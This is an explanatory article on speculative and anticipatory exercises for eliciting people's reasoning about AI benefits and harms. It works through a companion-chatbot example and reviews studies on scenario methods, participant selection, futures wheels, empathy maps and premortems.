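# Speculative and anticipatory exercises for drawing out people's reasoning about the benefits and harms of AI

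## What these exercises are and what they are used for

An elicitation exercise is a structured task that gets people to state possible effects of a technology and their reasons for expecting them. Suppose a company plans to sell a companion chatbot that stores what users tell it, asks about their day and talks for as long as they like. Before building it, the company gathers eight people and asks what could happen if such chatbots became common. One thinks a widower who lives alone would sleep better after a conversation at bedtime. Another thinks the same man would stop ringing his daughter. A third asks who gets the transcripts if the company goes bankrupt. The organisers record the reasons along with the effects, because the prediction about the daughter is more credible from someone who has watched a parent withdraw than from someone who is guessing.

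Researchers, companies and public bodies run these exercises in many formats. The exercises start from a use case, meaning a specific task that an AI system performs for specific people in a specific setting. Bedtime conversation for retired people and small-talk practice for shy teenagers are different use cases, and participants' answers will differ between them. The organisers may use a benefit-and-harm prompt, a question or set of questions that covers good and bad effects separately. They may also draw a futures wheel, a diagram with one change at the centre, around which the group adds first-, second- and third-order consequences (people talk to a bedtime chatbot, so they ring relatives less, so relatives notice an illness later). Participants can also write a scenario, a short account of a possible future situation, usually with a setting, characters and events. In speculative design,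 somebody creates an imagined product or situation to provoke discussion of its consequences, such as a letter telling the chatbot's users that the service will close on Friday.

Seed material is anything participants see before they give their own ideas, such as a story, an incident or a list of risks. A generated idea is a benefit, harm or remedy that an AI model writes and the organisers then show to participants. Either can help people who are stuck, but can also cause fixation, the tendency to keep producing ideas similar to those they have already seen. Afterwards, an analyst may sort the answers into a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of harm types, and measure their breadth, meaning how many types of benefit or harm they cover and how evenly. The company may use the results in an impact assessment, its systematic record of the system's likely benefits, risks and remedies.

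These exercises belong to foresight, the systematic exploration of several possible futures rather than the prediction of one. A forecaster might estimate the share of British adults who will use such a chatbot every week in 2030, and anyone could check the estimate in 2031. An opinion pollster would put fixed questions to a representative sample of the population and report how many people approve. The eight people at the table are not a representative sample, and the organisers want them to suggest effects that no questionnaire has listed. Red teaming requires a system to attack. Testers might, for instance, try to get the finished chatbot to encourage self-harm and record when they succeed. But the term is used loosely, and *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies "red-team" to discussions in which participants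 talk about stories without attacking a system.

### Will, can and should

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) sorts studies of the future by whether their users need to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. Each question has two types of scenario, which FoAM's *scenario methods* lists by name. A predictive scenario is either a forecast or a "what-if", which predicts what will happen under a certain condition, such as what will happen to a company's sales if the government bans companion chatbots for children. An explorative scenario can be external, dealing with things the company does not control, such as changing attitudes to loneliness, or strategic, dealing with the company's own options, such as charging by the minute. A normative scenario starts with an aim, such as less loneliness among people over 75, and works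 out a route to it. The route is preserving if it leaves present arrangements in place and transforming if it has to change them.

The question about companion chatbots belongs with questions about what can happen, even though it contains an "if". Börjeson and colleagues allow that one study may contain several types. Mixing them in a live session is risky, though, because a facilitator who slips from "could" to "will" halfway through collects answers to two questions and may not be able to separate them afterwards.

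A second set of distinctions concerns the futures themselves. In *The Futures Cone, use and history*, Voros (2017) defines possible futures as those that people think might happen, perhaps through knowledge that nobody has yet, and gives warp drive as an example. Plausible futures could happen given how people now understand the world to work, including its social processes. Probable futures are likely to happen, usually because of current trends. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Preferable futures are those that somebody thinks ought to happen, and because this is a value judgement, they can fall into any of the other classes. A chatbot that really loves its user is possible at most. A company closing overnight and leaving thousands of users grieving is plausible whether the chance is one in three or one in three hundred, because plausibility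 here concerns only whether something could happen. The people running an exercise can therefore have good reason to record an effect that every participant thinks is unlikely.

Voros treats each of these labels as a judgement made in the present, and notes that the first Moon landing passed through most of them before it happened. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by González and Heracleous of a more recent case at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the centre's director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that allowed for commercial and foreign space programmes. The leaders rejected them at a retreat in 2006, many of them because they found commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. SpaceX has flown NASA astronauts since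 2020. So when a participant calls an effect of companion chatbots absurd, the organisers learn what that participant currently believes, but little about whether the effect will happen.

### Where the methods came from

The business magazine strategy+business traces scenario planning to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. According to Chermack and colleagues, the French government, RAND and the US military took up scenario planning in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. Planners typically write a small set of contrasting, plausible scenarios and ask how the organisation would fare in each. This produces a strategy that can work in several futures and makes managers question their assumptions. Scenario planning can also become a formality.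 Chermack and colleagues summarise another study, in which Wade and colleagues read 24 large Australian companies' public reports on climate scenarios and found that many treated the work as a disclosure to get through.

Designers developed similar exercises separately and were less interested in planning. In *Speculative Everything*, Dunne and Raby (2013) call predicting technology "a pointless activity". Their scenarios often start from a what-if question and are deliberately provocative, simplified and fictional, so that people can discuss which futures they want. A scenario should still be scientifically possible, and a believable series of events, even an invented one, should lead to it from today. They also ask who a "preferable" future is preferable for and who decides, and answer that government and industry mostly decide. Julian Bleecker had described a related practice in the Near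 Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009), that of "making things that tell stories" to start conversations about how people might live with a technology. Neither approach promises to be right about the future. But Dunne and Raby also write that speculation lets people spot the causes of undesirable futures early, which is a claim about foresight that they offer no way to check.

Anticipatory governance brought these exercises into policy. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, Guston (2014) defines it as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines foresight, public engagement and integration (bringing social questions into the laboratory during research). Guston developed the idea around the US nanotechnology programme and answers critics who doubted, among other things, that a public that knew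 almost nothing about nanotechnology could contribute much. That objection is weaker when the subject is companion chatbots, because everyone knows something about having company and being without it.

The usual reason for asking people before there is anything to test is a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. Once the consequences are plain, control has become costly and slow. For example, the company can drop the feature that messages users who have been away for a day before launch, but once a million people depend on those messages, dropping it will hurt some of them and reduce revenue. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali make the same argument about AI in general in *ECHO*: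 as development advances, developers commit resources and have less room for fundamental changes.

However, the dilemma only partly supports the use of these exercises. Part of the dilemma is that little can be known early on about a technology's effects, and gathering eight people round a table does not solve that problem. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma more readily than they engage with Collingridge's own remedies. Many of those remedies keep decisions correctable, for instance by holding several technical options open and by choosing technology that still performs tolerably when the planners have made a mistake. On that reading, an exercise is useful if it helps the company identify which features it must be able to withdraw, even though nobody yet knows which ones it will have to withdraw.

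### How computing researchers use them

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) gives the best count of this work in computing. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that use scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. With four records added by hand, they had 555 to screen. They dropped 436 after reading the abstracts, most often because "scenario" meant something else, such as a set of road conditions for testing a self-driving car. They read the rest in full and dropped another 60, leaving 59.

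Of those 59 papers, 21 are mainly about AI, and all but one of the 21 appeared in 2022 or later. The whole set grew from an average of 2 papers a year in 2015–2020 to 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. These figures are a minimum, because Barnett and colleagues searched only one library and kept only full papers in English, which excluded many shorter pieces they considered relevant. Their search terms included "speculative design" and "speculative fiction" but not "design fiction". They also did not compare the rise with the growth of the library itself, though general growth would not easily explain a sevenfold increase.

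They then assigned each paper one main purpose.

| Main purpose | Papers | Share | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather stakeholders' needs and values | 22 | 37% | Journalists consider a deepfake detector through a game in the style of Dungeons and Dragons |
| Empower marginalised groups to imagine technological futures | 12 | 20% | Blind and low-vision people respond to spoken scenarios |
| Provoke ethical reflection and critical awareness | 10 | 17% | Computing students work with the television series *Black Mirror* |
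| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 | 17% | Researchers explore the dangers of connected home devices for children |
| Explore perceptions and impacts of novel technologies | 5 | 8% | People try out a stick for sharing smells as phones share photographs |

Twelve of the 22 papers on needs and values concern AI, as do all four of the 2024 papers on threats. Participants' role ranged from ranking options that researchers had written to running the whole process. Only about one paper in six set out mainly to anticipate threats. The much more common aim was to learn what people need and value, which can succeed even if none of the imagined events happens. It would therefore be wrong to judge most of this literature by how well it predicts events, or to credit it with a record of prediction.

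### What an exercise can claim

Organisers may claim that an exercise broadens what participants consider, reveals how they reason, or anticipates effects the technology will have. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

To show that an exercise widened the range of effects people considered, the organisers need a comparison. Eight people who list forty effects of companion chatbots after an hour with a futures wheel might have listed forty with a blank sheet of paper. Zhao and colleagues compared three groups, 45 participants in all, who filled in model cards (structured descriptions of an AI system's intended use, benefits and harms) for health applications. One group worked unaided, another first read stories about benefits and harms, and a third discussed such stories with simulated experts. The unaided group put 79% of its harms into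 three of the 17 types used to classify them, while both story groups spread theirs more evenly. This is direct evidence of greater breadth, but the sample was small and made up mostly of technical people at a university, and the two coders who sorted the harms agreed only moderately. The result does not show whether any of the additional harms would occur.

Showing that an exercise reveals people's reasoning requires a record of their reasons and some test of whether the analyst has interpreted them correctly. A participant who writes "loneliness" on a sticky note could mean that the chatbot relieves it, causes it or hides it from the family. One useful test is to change the case and see which answers change. For example, if the user is a fourteen-year-old girl instead of a widower, do participants worry about her school friends instead of his daughter's phone calls? Tantalaki and colleagues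 took a similar approach. They wrote short hypothetical cases of biased AI in disease diagnosis and hiring, each tied to a particular stakeholder, and asked people and a language model which harms might follow. The links between biases and harms varied with the setting. The researchers describe their results as perceived associations and plausible consequences, which is accurate because they measured judgements and did not observe harms.

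The claim that these exercises anticipate effects is the hardest to support. Supporting it requires a dated record of what participants said and a later check that counts both the effects they missed and the ones they named that never occurred. A single success is weak evidence. The study of the Johnson Space Center scenarios, which now look prescient, was led by someone with more than three decades inside NASA and looked back on one case whose outcome was already known. An exercise can also look mistaken because it helped prevent the harm it identified. If the company hears about the grieving users and builds a gentle way to close accounts, for example, that harm may never appear.

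These differences also bear on a dispute about whether people or AI should imagine the harms. AI tools can now produce lists of possible harms, so a company that wanted only a list would not need the eight people. Zhao and colleagues object that, as ethical reflection becomes automated, people may rely on the AI's judgement in place of their own and become worse at recognising problems that depend on context. This matters in practice because many harms emerge only after release, in particular circumstances, as when a mental-health application fails to detect a crisis in an adolescent or in somebody using a second language. Staff who have thought through such cases for themselves should be better able to notice them. On the other side, Tantalaki and colleagues point to work in which language models identified harms that experienced developers might overlook. But they combine a model's answers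 with people's because a model alone misses context and lived experience.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues cannot show that reflecting works better than accepting a ready-made list of harms, because no group received such a list. An AI model also wrote the stories, which depicted harms, and the simulated experts discussed them, so some of the added breadth may be recall. How much this matters depends on what the exercise is for. If the company needs a full list of risks for its impact assessment, it can use good ideas from any source. The source matters more to a researcher who wants to know how people reason, because a participant who simply agrees with a harm shown on the screen ticks the same box as one who had been worrying about it for years.

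## Choosing who takes part

The company with the companion chatbot has to choose the eight participants. It could invite its own engineers, or professionals whose work the chatbot will affect, such as carers and counsellors. It could also invite people who would use the chatbot or live with someone who does, or members of the public with no connection to it. Each group would list different effects. An engineer knows that an update can change the chatbot's manner overnight. A carer has seen families visit less once they believe someone else is keeping an eye on their father. The widower knows what he would tell a machine but never his daughter. Someone from outside may ask why the company keeps the transcripts at all, which the engineers stopped asking long ago.

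Organisers often turn to experts first, but experts may understate harms. Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, cite research showing that scientists required to describe the social impact of their work tend to list only its benefits or promise education and outreach. Developers may also have little incentive to disclose the harms they can foresee. Laypeople have less reason to hide harms, but they usually see only a short description of the system and cannot examine how it works.

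### How much say participants get

The same people will contribute different things depending on what the organisers let them do. Barnett and colleagues sorted the 59 papers in their review using four levels of participation that Delgado and colleagues set out for AI design.

| Level | What participants do | Papers | Who wrote the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank, choose between or comment on options that somebody else wrote | 21 | Experts 19, mixed 2 |
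| Include | Alter the researchers' options, or give feedback that can change the outcome | 13 | Experts 3, non-experts 2, mixed 6, language models 2 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | Experts 5, non-experts 5, mixed 7 |
| Own | Co-design everything and have authority over the outcome | 5 | Non-experts 5 |

In the other three papers, the authors wrote and judged the scenarios by themselves. "Expert" here means anyone with a professional background in the technology or its field of use, so a nurse assessing a hospital system counts. Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 27 of the 56 participatory papers, and non-experts helped write them in another 27.

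Barnett and colleagues point out that papers on needs and values tended to stay at the lowest level of participation, consulting. This limits what researchers can learn, because someone who ranks five consequences on a researcher's list cannot add a sixth. However, fixed options let researchers compare answers from different groups, such as carers and widowers, because everyone responds to the same text.

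At the other end of the scale, residents in one project with the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed what energy technology they wanted, while researchers only helped to run the walks. But the scale measures only participants' authority over the exercise, not over the technology, so the widower and his neighbours could plan a whole workshop and the company could still launch the chatbot unchanged.

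### What more people add

Barnett had earlier worked with Diakopoulos on the narrower question of how much each extra layperson contributes. They reused data from Algorithm Tips, a database that helps journalists find stories about algorithms in US government. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had read a brief description of each algorithm. The workers had rated the statement that it could create negative impacts in society, from 1 (completely agree) to 5 (completely disagree), and explained their ratings. Barnett and Diakopoulos removed explanations that gave no real reason, leaving 2,560 explanations for 745 algorithms.

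They used a topic model, software that groups texts by wording and meaning, to help identify 21 topics of four kinds. Valence topics record whether the worker thought the algorithm was good, bad or neither. Societal domains are areas of life, such as the environment (in 43% of explanations) or healthcare other than COVID (14%). Impact types are kinds of effect, such as efficiency (26%) or financial cost (22%). Algorithm concerns cover privacy (25%), bias and harmful results (about 10% each).

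On average, one worker raised 3 topics, two raised 5 between them, three raised 6.5, four 7.8 and five 8.7. Barnett and Diakopoulos describe this as a fourfold gain, but by their averages it is slightly less than threefold. Roughly two of the 8.7 topics are valence topics, which don't specify what the effect would be. The increase from four workers to five is also less certain than the increase from one to two, because only a fifth of the algorithms had five usable explanations.

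The extra participants helped identify further harms in one case, where an algorithm picked out high-risk factories for officials to inspect. Its designers had presumably thought about risk and public safety. Some workers also reasoned that if an inspection closed a factory unnecessarily, its employees could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health might suffer.

The crowd also missed some concerns. Barnett and Diakopoulos compared its topics with an established list of ethical concerns about algorithms. The workers had recognised biased data and, more vaguely, unfair outcomes, but no topic clearly matched the difficulty of understanding how an algorithm reaches its results, who is responsible for harm, or large changes in society. This was partly because nobody had asked about responsibility. Still, an organiser who cares about opaque models can't rely on a crowd to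 bring them up from a one-paragraph description.

Barnett and Diakopoulos attribute the gains to cognitive diversity, meaning that people with different backgrounds notice different things. They acknowledge that they may have measured "cognitive volume", or more talk. They did not give the task to five engineers or to five people with similar lives, though either comparison would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

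### Lawyers and citizens on the same subject

*Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. In March and April 2025, the researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online research panel. Half were from the EU and half from the US, and each half had 25 legal professionals and 25 other citizens. Each person wrote a story about how generative AI might affect a legal dispute five years later. The researchers sorted the uses, risks and benefits they found into broad categories and counted how many stories in each group touched on each category. The table shows the sums of those counts.

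| Group (25 stories each) | Uses of AI | Risks | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU legal professionals | 41 | 30 | 23 |
| EU citizens | 30 | 23 | 14 |
| US legal professionals | 53 | 21 | 25 |
| US citizens | 36 | 27 | 27 |

The clearest difference is that professionals knew enough to imagine more uses for AI. Of the 50 professionals, 12 wrote about AI handling case management, such as assigning the morning's cases to staff, which no citizen mentioned. Citizens, especially in the EU, wrote more about the loss of human contact, for example when people in a dispute consult software instead of talking to each other. Lawyers mentioned damage to jobs and professional reputations more often than citizens did, but still rarely. All four groups raised AI errors more than any other risk and expected savings in cost and time to about the same degree.

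Legal professionals mentioned the most risks in the EU but the fewest in the US, so being a lawyer did not consistently make people more worried or more hopeful. American participants were more hopeful about fairness, and American citizens in particular were more hopeful about the quality of the AI's work. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that EU citizens tend to be more critical than American ones, but the counts only partly support this. EU citizens mentioned half as many benefits, but also fewer risks and uses, so they may just have put less into their stories.

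Kieslich and colleagues present these differences as trends and ran no significance tests. Age could explain some of the regional gap, since the EU citizens were 30 on average and the US citizens 38. The 25 EU citizens also came from eight countries. A "legal professional" was anyone who had told Prolific that their sector or job function was legal, which could include a law firm's office manager.

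### Asking people to imagine another role

Researchers may be tempted to ask whoever is available to imagine being a hospital manager, because finding real ones takes time. For their study of biased AI in diagnosis and hiring, Tantalaki and colleagues asked 251 students at two European universities, mostly from computing and related subjects, to imagine themselves in such roles. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, each student read two of the cases as the patient or applicant, the developer, or the hospital or company, and chose up to two harms from a list. For the patient and applicant roles, students also answered a separate question about harms to the marginalised group concerned. The researchers then pooled the students' answers with a language model's.

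The harms people chose differed greatly by domain. When the training data left some people out, 60% of the answers for the patient were damage to health and well-being, while 58% of those for the job applicant were a lost opportunity. The harms also differed by role. When people used a system outside its intended purpose, for instance letting it decide when it was built to assist, the most common answer was loss of control for the developer of the hiring system (56%) and more work for the hospital (50%). For the patient, the most common answers were damage to health (47%) and alienation (42%).

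These percentages come from about sixteen answers per case. Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether different biases led to different harms within each of the eight combinations of role and domain. The evidence was strong for marginalised patient groups (p = 0.001). Another four combinations passed only a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, and the remaining three showed no detectable difference. They did not test for differences between roles or between diagnosis and hiring, so those contrasts are descriptive. Part of the contrast for marginalised groups comes from the design, because the question about them offered a different list of harms, such as stereotyping and erasure.

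The weight given to the students' answers should depend on their experience of each role. Most students have been patients and many have applied for jobs, but few have run a hospital. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that they collected lay perceptions of harms to each role, and recommend repeating the work with people who hold those roles.

### Whose futures people imagine

Even when organisers look for the right people, they tend to look in familiar places. *Eliciting Tech Futures Among Black Young Adults* (Harrington and Dillahunt, 2021) takes up earlier critics' argument that the practice and theory of speculative design come mostly from universities in wealthy countries, and that its scenarios centre on the needs of affluent white citizens and rarely include marginalised people. Leaving people out affects the results of an exercise as well as its fairness. A design team that has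 never depended on a benefits office may not think to ask what happens when the office's chatbot misunderstands a claimant.

Harrington and Dillahunt ran remote workshops during the COVID-19 pandemic with Black young adults in a summer design programme on Chicago's South Side. The participants invented utopian and dystopian futures and the technology in them. Even the utopias contained racism and poverty. Harrington and Dillahunt ask how anyone can imagine technology in a world without racism when they have never lived in one. *Speculative method-making for feminist futures* similarly reports that participants in another youth project struggled to break away from "the dead weight of the present".

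Those utopias might disappoint an organiser who wanted wild ideas, but they are informative for someone studying how people reason, because the participants treated racism as a condition that any new technology would have to operate in. An open-ended exercise does not give everyone the same freedom to imagine. Harrington and Dillahunt mention an earlier study that found a comparable pattern, in which students from affluent families designed a school of the future with sprawling grounds, while students from poorer areas described buildings much like the ones they knew.

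Some researchers have responded by changing the prompts. *Speculative Blackness* (Bray and Harrington, 2021) bases its prompts on Afrofuturism, a tradition in art and fiction that imagines the future of the African diaspora through science, technology and music. Bray and Harrington wanted a resource that both designers and non-designers could use to work on a community's concerns. In *Black to the Future* (Klassen, Mendy and colleagues, 2024), Black women, femmes and non-binary people brainstormed aloud as a group, and the researchers then turned their ideas into scenarios and digital artefacts.

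Exercises based on the television series *Black Mirror* also work with participants other than computing students. In *Putting the "Black" in Black Mirror*, Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) asked Black women and femmes to pitch their own episodes. The pitches dealt with survival, resistance and re-imagined technology, and participants used them to describe better alternatives as well as to criticise existing systems. In *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues ran two workshops with ten Black Americans on futures with and against AI. The participants told stories in which the technology failed.

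Other projects have shared control with a local organisation that predated the research. *Eliciting Alternative Economic Futures with Working-Class Detroiters*, by Dillahunt, Lu and Velazquez, describes workshops held in collaboration with Detroit Action, a community group where Velazquez works. In *Who Gets to Future?*, O'Leary, Zewde and colleagues followed a Seattle group called Africatown as it designed and built an installation in a historically Black neighbourhood that had suffered decades of disinvestment and displacement. Unlike most speculative workshops, this project left a physical structure in place.

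The review by Barnett and colleagues includes twelve papers on marginalised groups. Five involved Black people and other people of colour, four involved disabled or chronically ill people, two involved indigenous communities and one involved Iraqi refugees in Australia. All four papers on disability and illness used something besides text. An organiser who sends out a four-page written scenario will exclude some of the people it describes.

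Ten workshop participants cannot speak for Black Americans in general, and unless a different group does the same task, nobody can tell which of their ideas the usual participants would have missed. Even without that comparison, there is still a reason to invite them, because people who will live with a technology have a claim to be heard even when they repeat what others have said.

### How many people, and from where

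Researchers often stop recruiting at thematic saturation, the point at which new participants no longer add new themes. In a check on a small number of algorithms, Barnett and Diakopoulos found signs of saturation after about five workers for every kind of topic except impact types. But broader themes saturate sooner. Under their labels, a fear of hackers and a fear of a violent husband who reads the transcripts would both count as privacy, so finer labels would have required more people. Saturation in one group also doesn't show that people from another group would add no new themes.

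A small group can easily miss a harm. Suppose one person in twenty would mention a particular harm. If the company picks eight people at random, the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.95 to the power of eight, or 66%. With 25 people it is still 28%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. The calculation assumes that everyone answers independently and that the company can reach the people who would name the harm. If women with controlling husbands never answer the advertisement, the company could include them by inviting three through a refuge, but not by recruiting more people through the same advertisement.

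Online panels make it affordable to recruit many people, but some of the responses are poor. Barnett and Diakopoulos's filter rejected a third of the explanations that Mechanical Turk workers gave across all the questions. Kieslich and colleagues ran every story through an AI-text detector and wrote to anyone whose story it rated as more than 80% likely to be machine-written, asking them to withdraw if the rating was correct. Nineteen people withdrew, 15 of them American. The procedure relied on participants' honesty, and stories that scored 80% or less stayed in. Machine-written stories are a bigger problem here than in an ordinary survey, because they contain none of the personal experience that the researchers recruited participants for. Prolific participants also needed good English, even though they could write in their native language, so the EU groups left out many people who might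 struggle most with an English-speaking legal assistant.

### Matching people to the purpose

For the companion chatbot, the choice might look like this.

| What the company wants | Whom to invite | How much say | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find technical faults and gaps in responsibility | Engineers and lawyers, some from outside the company | Consult | They may overlook effects on daily life |
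| Learn how the chatbot would change a job | Carers and counsellors, both junior and senior | Include or collaborate | A job title does not guarantee experience |
| Collect many types of effect | Varied laypeople, at least five for each use case, plus a few specialists | Consult, with room for reasons | More answers may not mean more kinds of answer |
| Find harms to a particular group | Members of that group, through an organisation they trust | Collaborate or own | A few people cannot represent the whole group |
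| Decide which features to build or drop | People who would live with the result | Own, with a written promise about what they can change | The company may ignore the outcome |
| Measure how common an opinion is | A representative sample, with fixed questions | Consult | The questions miss effects that nobody listed |

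## Running a group exercise: consequence maps, games and fictional products

Now that the company has its eight people in a room, a facilitator who only describes the companion chatbot and asks for comments may be met with silence. McDermott (2023) recalls a 2022 workshop where the psychologist Gary Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

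*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) gives two reasons why free discussion loses ideas. The first is production blocking. Only one person can talk at a time, and while the others wait, they may forget their ideas or decide they no longer fit. The second is evaluation apprehension, the fear of what others will think. For example, a junior engineer may suspect that a chatbot's "I missed you today" messages work by making people feel guilty, but keep quiet because the manager who designed them is in the room.

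Production blocking gets worse as the group grows. Alberta CoLab's *Future Wheel* recommends 2 to 20 participants and between half an hour and an hour for a consequence map. Twenty people sharing half an hour equally get 90 seconds each. Eight people sharing forty minutes get five minutes each, or ten if they split into two tables of four. Two tables also give the company two maps to compare, but one table may have nobody who has looked after an elderly parent.

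A few minutes of silent writing before anyone speaks helps with both problems, because everyone can write at once and writing on an unsigned card is less embarrassing than speaking up. The facilitator can also use the cards to check the discussion. If they contain thirty different ideas and the group has discussed nine, the group is missing most of them.

### The futures wheel

*The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) describes a method that Glenn invented in 1971 as an education student. It requires only paper, a pen and someone to lead. Govers and colleagues adapted it for AI by asking teams to imagine that a use of AI had become mainstream, and added the last step below.

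1. The leader writes the central change in the middle of a large sheet, for example "Companion chatbots are as common as television", and draws an oval round it.
2. The leader asks, "If this happens, what happens next?" and writes each answer at the end of a short spoke. These answers form the first ring.
3. The leader tells the group to forget the middle of the sheet and asks what would follow from each effect in the first ring. Each gets two or three spokes of its own, which form the second ring.
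4. The group repeats this for a third ring. TU Graz's *Futures Wheel* gives three rings as the usual depth and four as rarer.
5. Participants colour each effect as good, bad or neutral, add any related benefits and risks that they now notice, and sort the effects into groups. They then suggest remedies for the bad ones.

In the fast version of the exercise, people call out effects with little or no criticism and edit the wheel afterwards. In the slow version, they discuss each effect first and enter it only if everyone finds it plausible. Peter Wagschal called this requirement the rule of unanimity and argued that without it, a group soon reaches conclusions too speculative to be useful.

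The rule excludes more suggestions as the group grows. Suppose one participant suggests an effect and each of the others independently has a 90% chance of accepting it. The effect gets onto the wheel 48% of the time in a group of eight and 73% of the time in a group of four. The excluded effects are likely to be ones that only one person has experienced. If the group drops a suggestion because someone says "I've never heard of anyone doing that", the wheel becomes a record of what the group has in common. A second sheet would preserve the rejected effects and the reason for each rejection. Glenn's proposal for an online version is less strict, since the size of each oval could show how many people named the effect.

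Part of a wheel for the companion chatbot might look like this.

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| People who live alone have something to talk to at three in the morning (good) | Fewer of them ring night helplines just for a chat (good) | Charities see calls fall and close the lines at night, so a caller in crisis gets a recorded message (bad) |
| Users tell the chatbot things they have told nobody else (neutral) | The company holds a dated record of people's worst nights (bad) | Lawyers in custody disputes ask for the transcripts (bad) |
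| Shy teenagers practise small talk (good) | Some of them start conversations at school (good) | They lose interest in the chatbot and cancel (good for them, bad for the company) |

In the first row, a benefit turns into a harm two steps later, and the harm falls on a different person. The caller in crisis may never have used a companion chatbot, so a survey of satisfied users would not reveal the problem. The chain may also form a loop, because closing the helplines would send more people to the chatbots. Glenn's example of a loop is motorways, which bring more drivers, more congestion and then more motorways. The last row shows that a colour means little until the group agrees whom the effect is good or bad for.

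Contradictions can be useful too. The futurist David Snyder worked with the US National Security Agency on a wheel about the agency's growing dependence on software, which included both "more control" and "less control". The two came from different first-ring effects, and Glenn takes this as a sign that managers could react to the same event in different ways. If one group writes that teenagers will make more friends and another writes that they will make fewer, the facilitator can ask what would have to differ between teenagers for both to be true.

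The wheel makes every effect look equally likely and equally soon. Even if each link in the helpline chain had a 60% chance of following from the one before, the lines would have only about a 22% chance of closing. Glenn warns against treating a wheel as a forecast, and adds that people may mistake a correlation for a cause. But in the standard instructions, the leader asks for the "most likely" effects in the second ring, which slightly encourages people to read the wheel as a forecast. A company looking for serious harms should ask for plausible effects instead.

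Forgetting the middle of the sheet helps people move on, but it can also take them far from the subject. The facilitator can check for this by reading a chain backwards and asking whether the last effect would happen anyway. For example, charities may be closing night lines for lack of money, in which case the chatbot is at most one of several causes. Glenn calls a wheel with too many crossing lines "intellectual spaghetti". A wheel has reached that stage if participants can't retell a chain without help.

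Another common failure is a wheel that reflects one profession. Glenn became dissatisfied with the original version because economists, for instance, tended to list economic effects and give less attention to culture or the environment. In a second version, the group therefore has to consider a fixed set of areas, such as politics, technology, education and public welfare. This probably produces a more complete map for an impact assessment, but it makes breadth harder to interpret, since a wheel may cover eight areas only because the facilitator drew eight boxes. To learn what people think of for themselves, a researcher should run the open version first and add the areas afterwards in another colour.

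In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) divided 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams of three or four. The teams produced 204 risks using a wheel, or about 19 per team. Every team had read a list of risks first, so a team without one might produce fewer. A wheel also doesn't produce solutions, as Alberta CoLab points out, so Govers and colleagues followed it with a separate round on remedies.

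### Empathy mapping

An empathy map covers one person, whereas a futures wheel can cover a whole society without mentioning anyone in particular. The group picks a stakeholder, someone the system affects, and fills in what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues had each team choose two stakeholders, one they could relate to and one they could not. Teams either invented their stakeholders or chose them from a set of characters who varied in age, gender, job and background.

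The eight participants might begin with the widower's daughter, who lives three hours away.

| Part of the map | The daughter |
|---|---|
| Sees | Her father's phone propped against the teapot when she visits |
| Says | "I'm so glad you've got someone to talk to" |
| Does | Rings on Sundays, where she used to ring every other day |
| Hears | Her father quoting the chatbot's opinion of his new tablets |
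| Thinks | It knows more about his hip than I do |
| Feels | Relieved, and then guilty about the relief |

The useful material is often in the differences between the boxes. A satisfaction survey would count what the daughter says as a benefit, but what she does and feels suggests that the chatbot has made her feel free to withdraw. The box for what she hears raises a separate problem, because her father is taking medical advice from a product sold for companionship. For the stakeholder who is harder to relate to, the group could choose a contractor who reads flagged transcripts all day to check whether users are in danger.

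Govers and colleagues treat the empathy map as a way to narrow a group's thinking and the futures wheel as a way to broaden it. The empathy map therefore suits the second half of a session, when the group has already mapped the effects and wants to know how one of them would feel to the people experiencing it.

The main risk with empathy maps is that people fill in a stereotype, because there may be nobody in the room who knows what that person's life is like. The exercise in which Tantalaki and colleagues asked students to imagine running a hospital has the same weakness. One sign of a stereotype is that the "thinks" and "says" boxes contain the same sentence. Another is that every entry is about the chatbot and none mentions the daughter's job or children. The facilitator can ask "How do you know?" about each entry and mark whether the answer was experience, something a friend said or a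 guess. A better check is to show the finished map to a few people who have a parent living alone and record what they cross out.

### The premortem

A premortem makes it somewhat less awkward for people planning a product to say that it will fail, by asking them to imagine that it already has. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how the leader briefs the team on the plan and then tells them that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the kind they would normally leave out for fear of seeming impolitic. Each person then reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until every reason has been listed. Afterwards, the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

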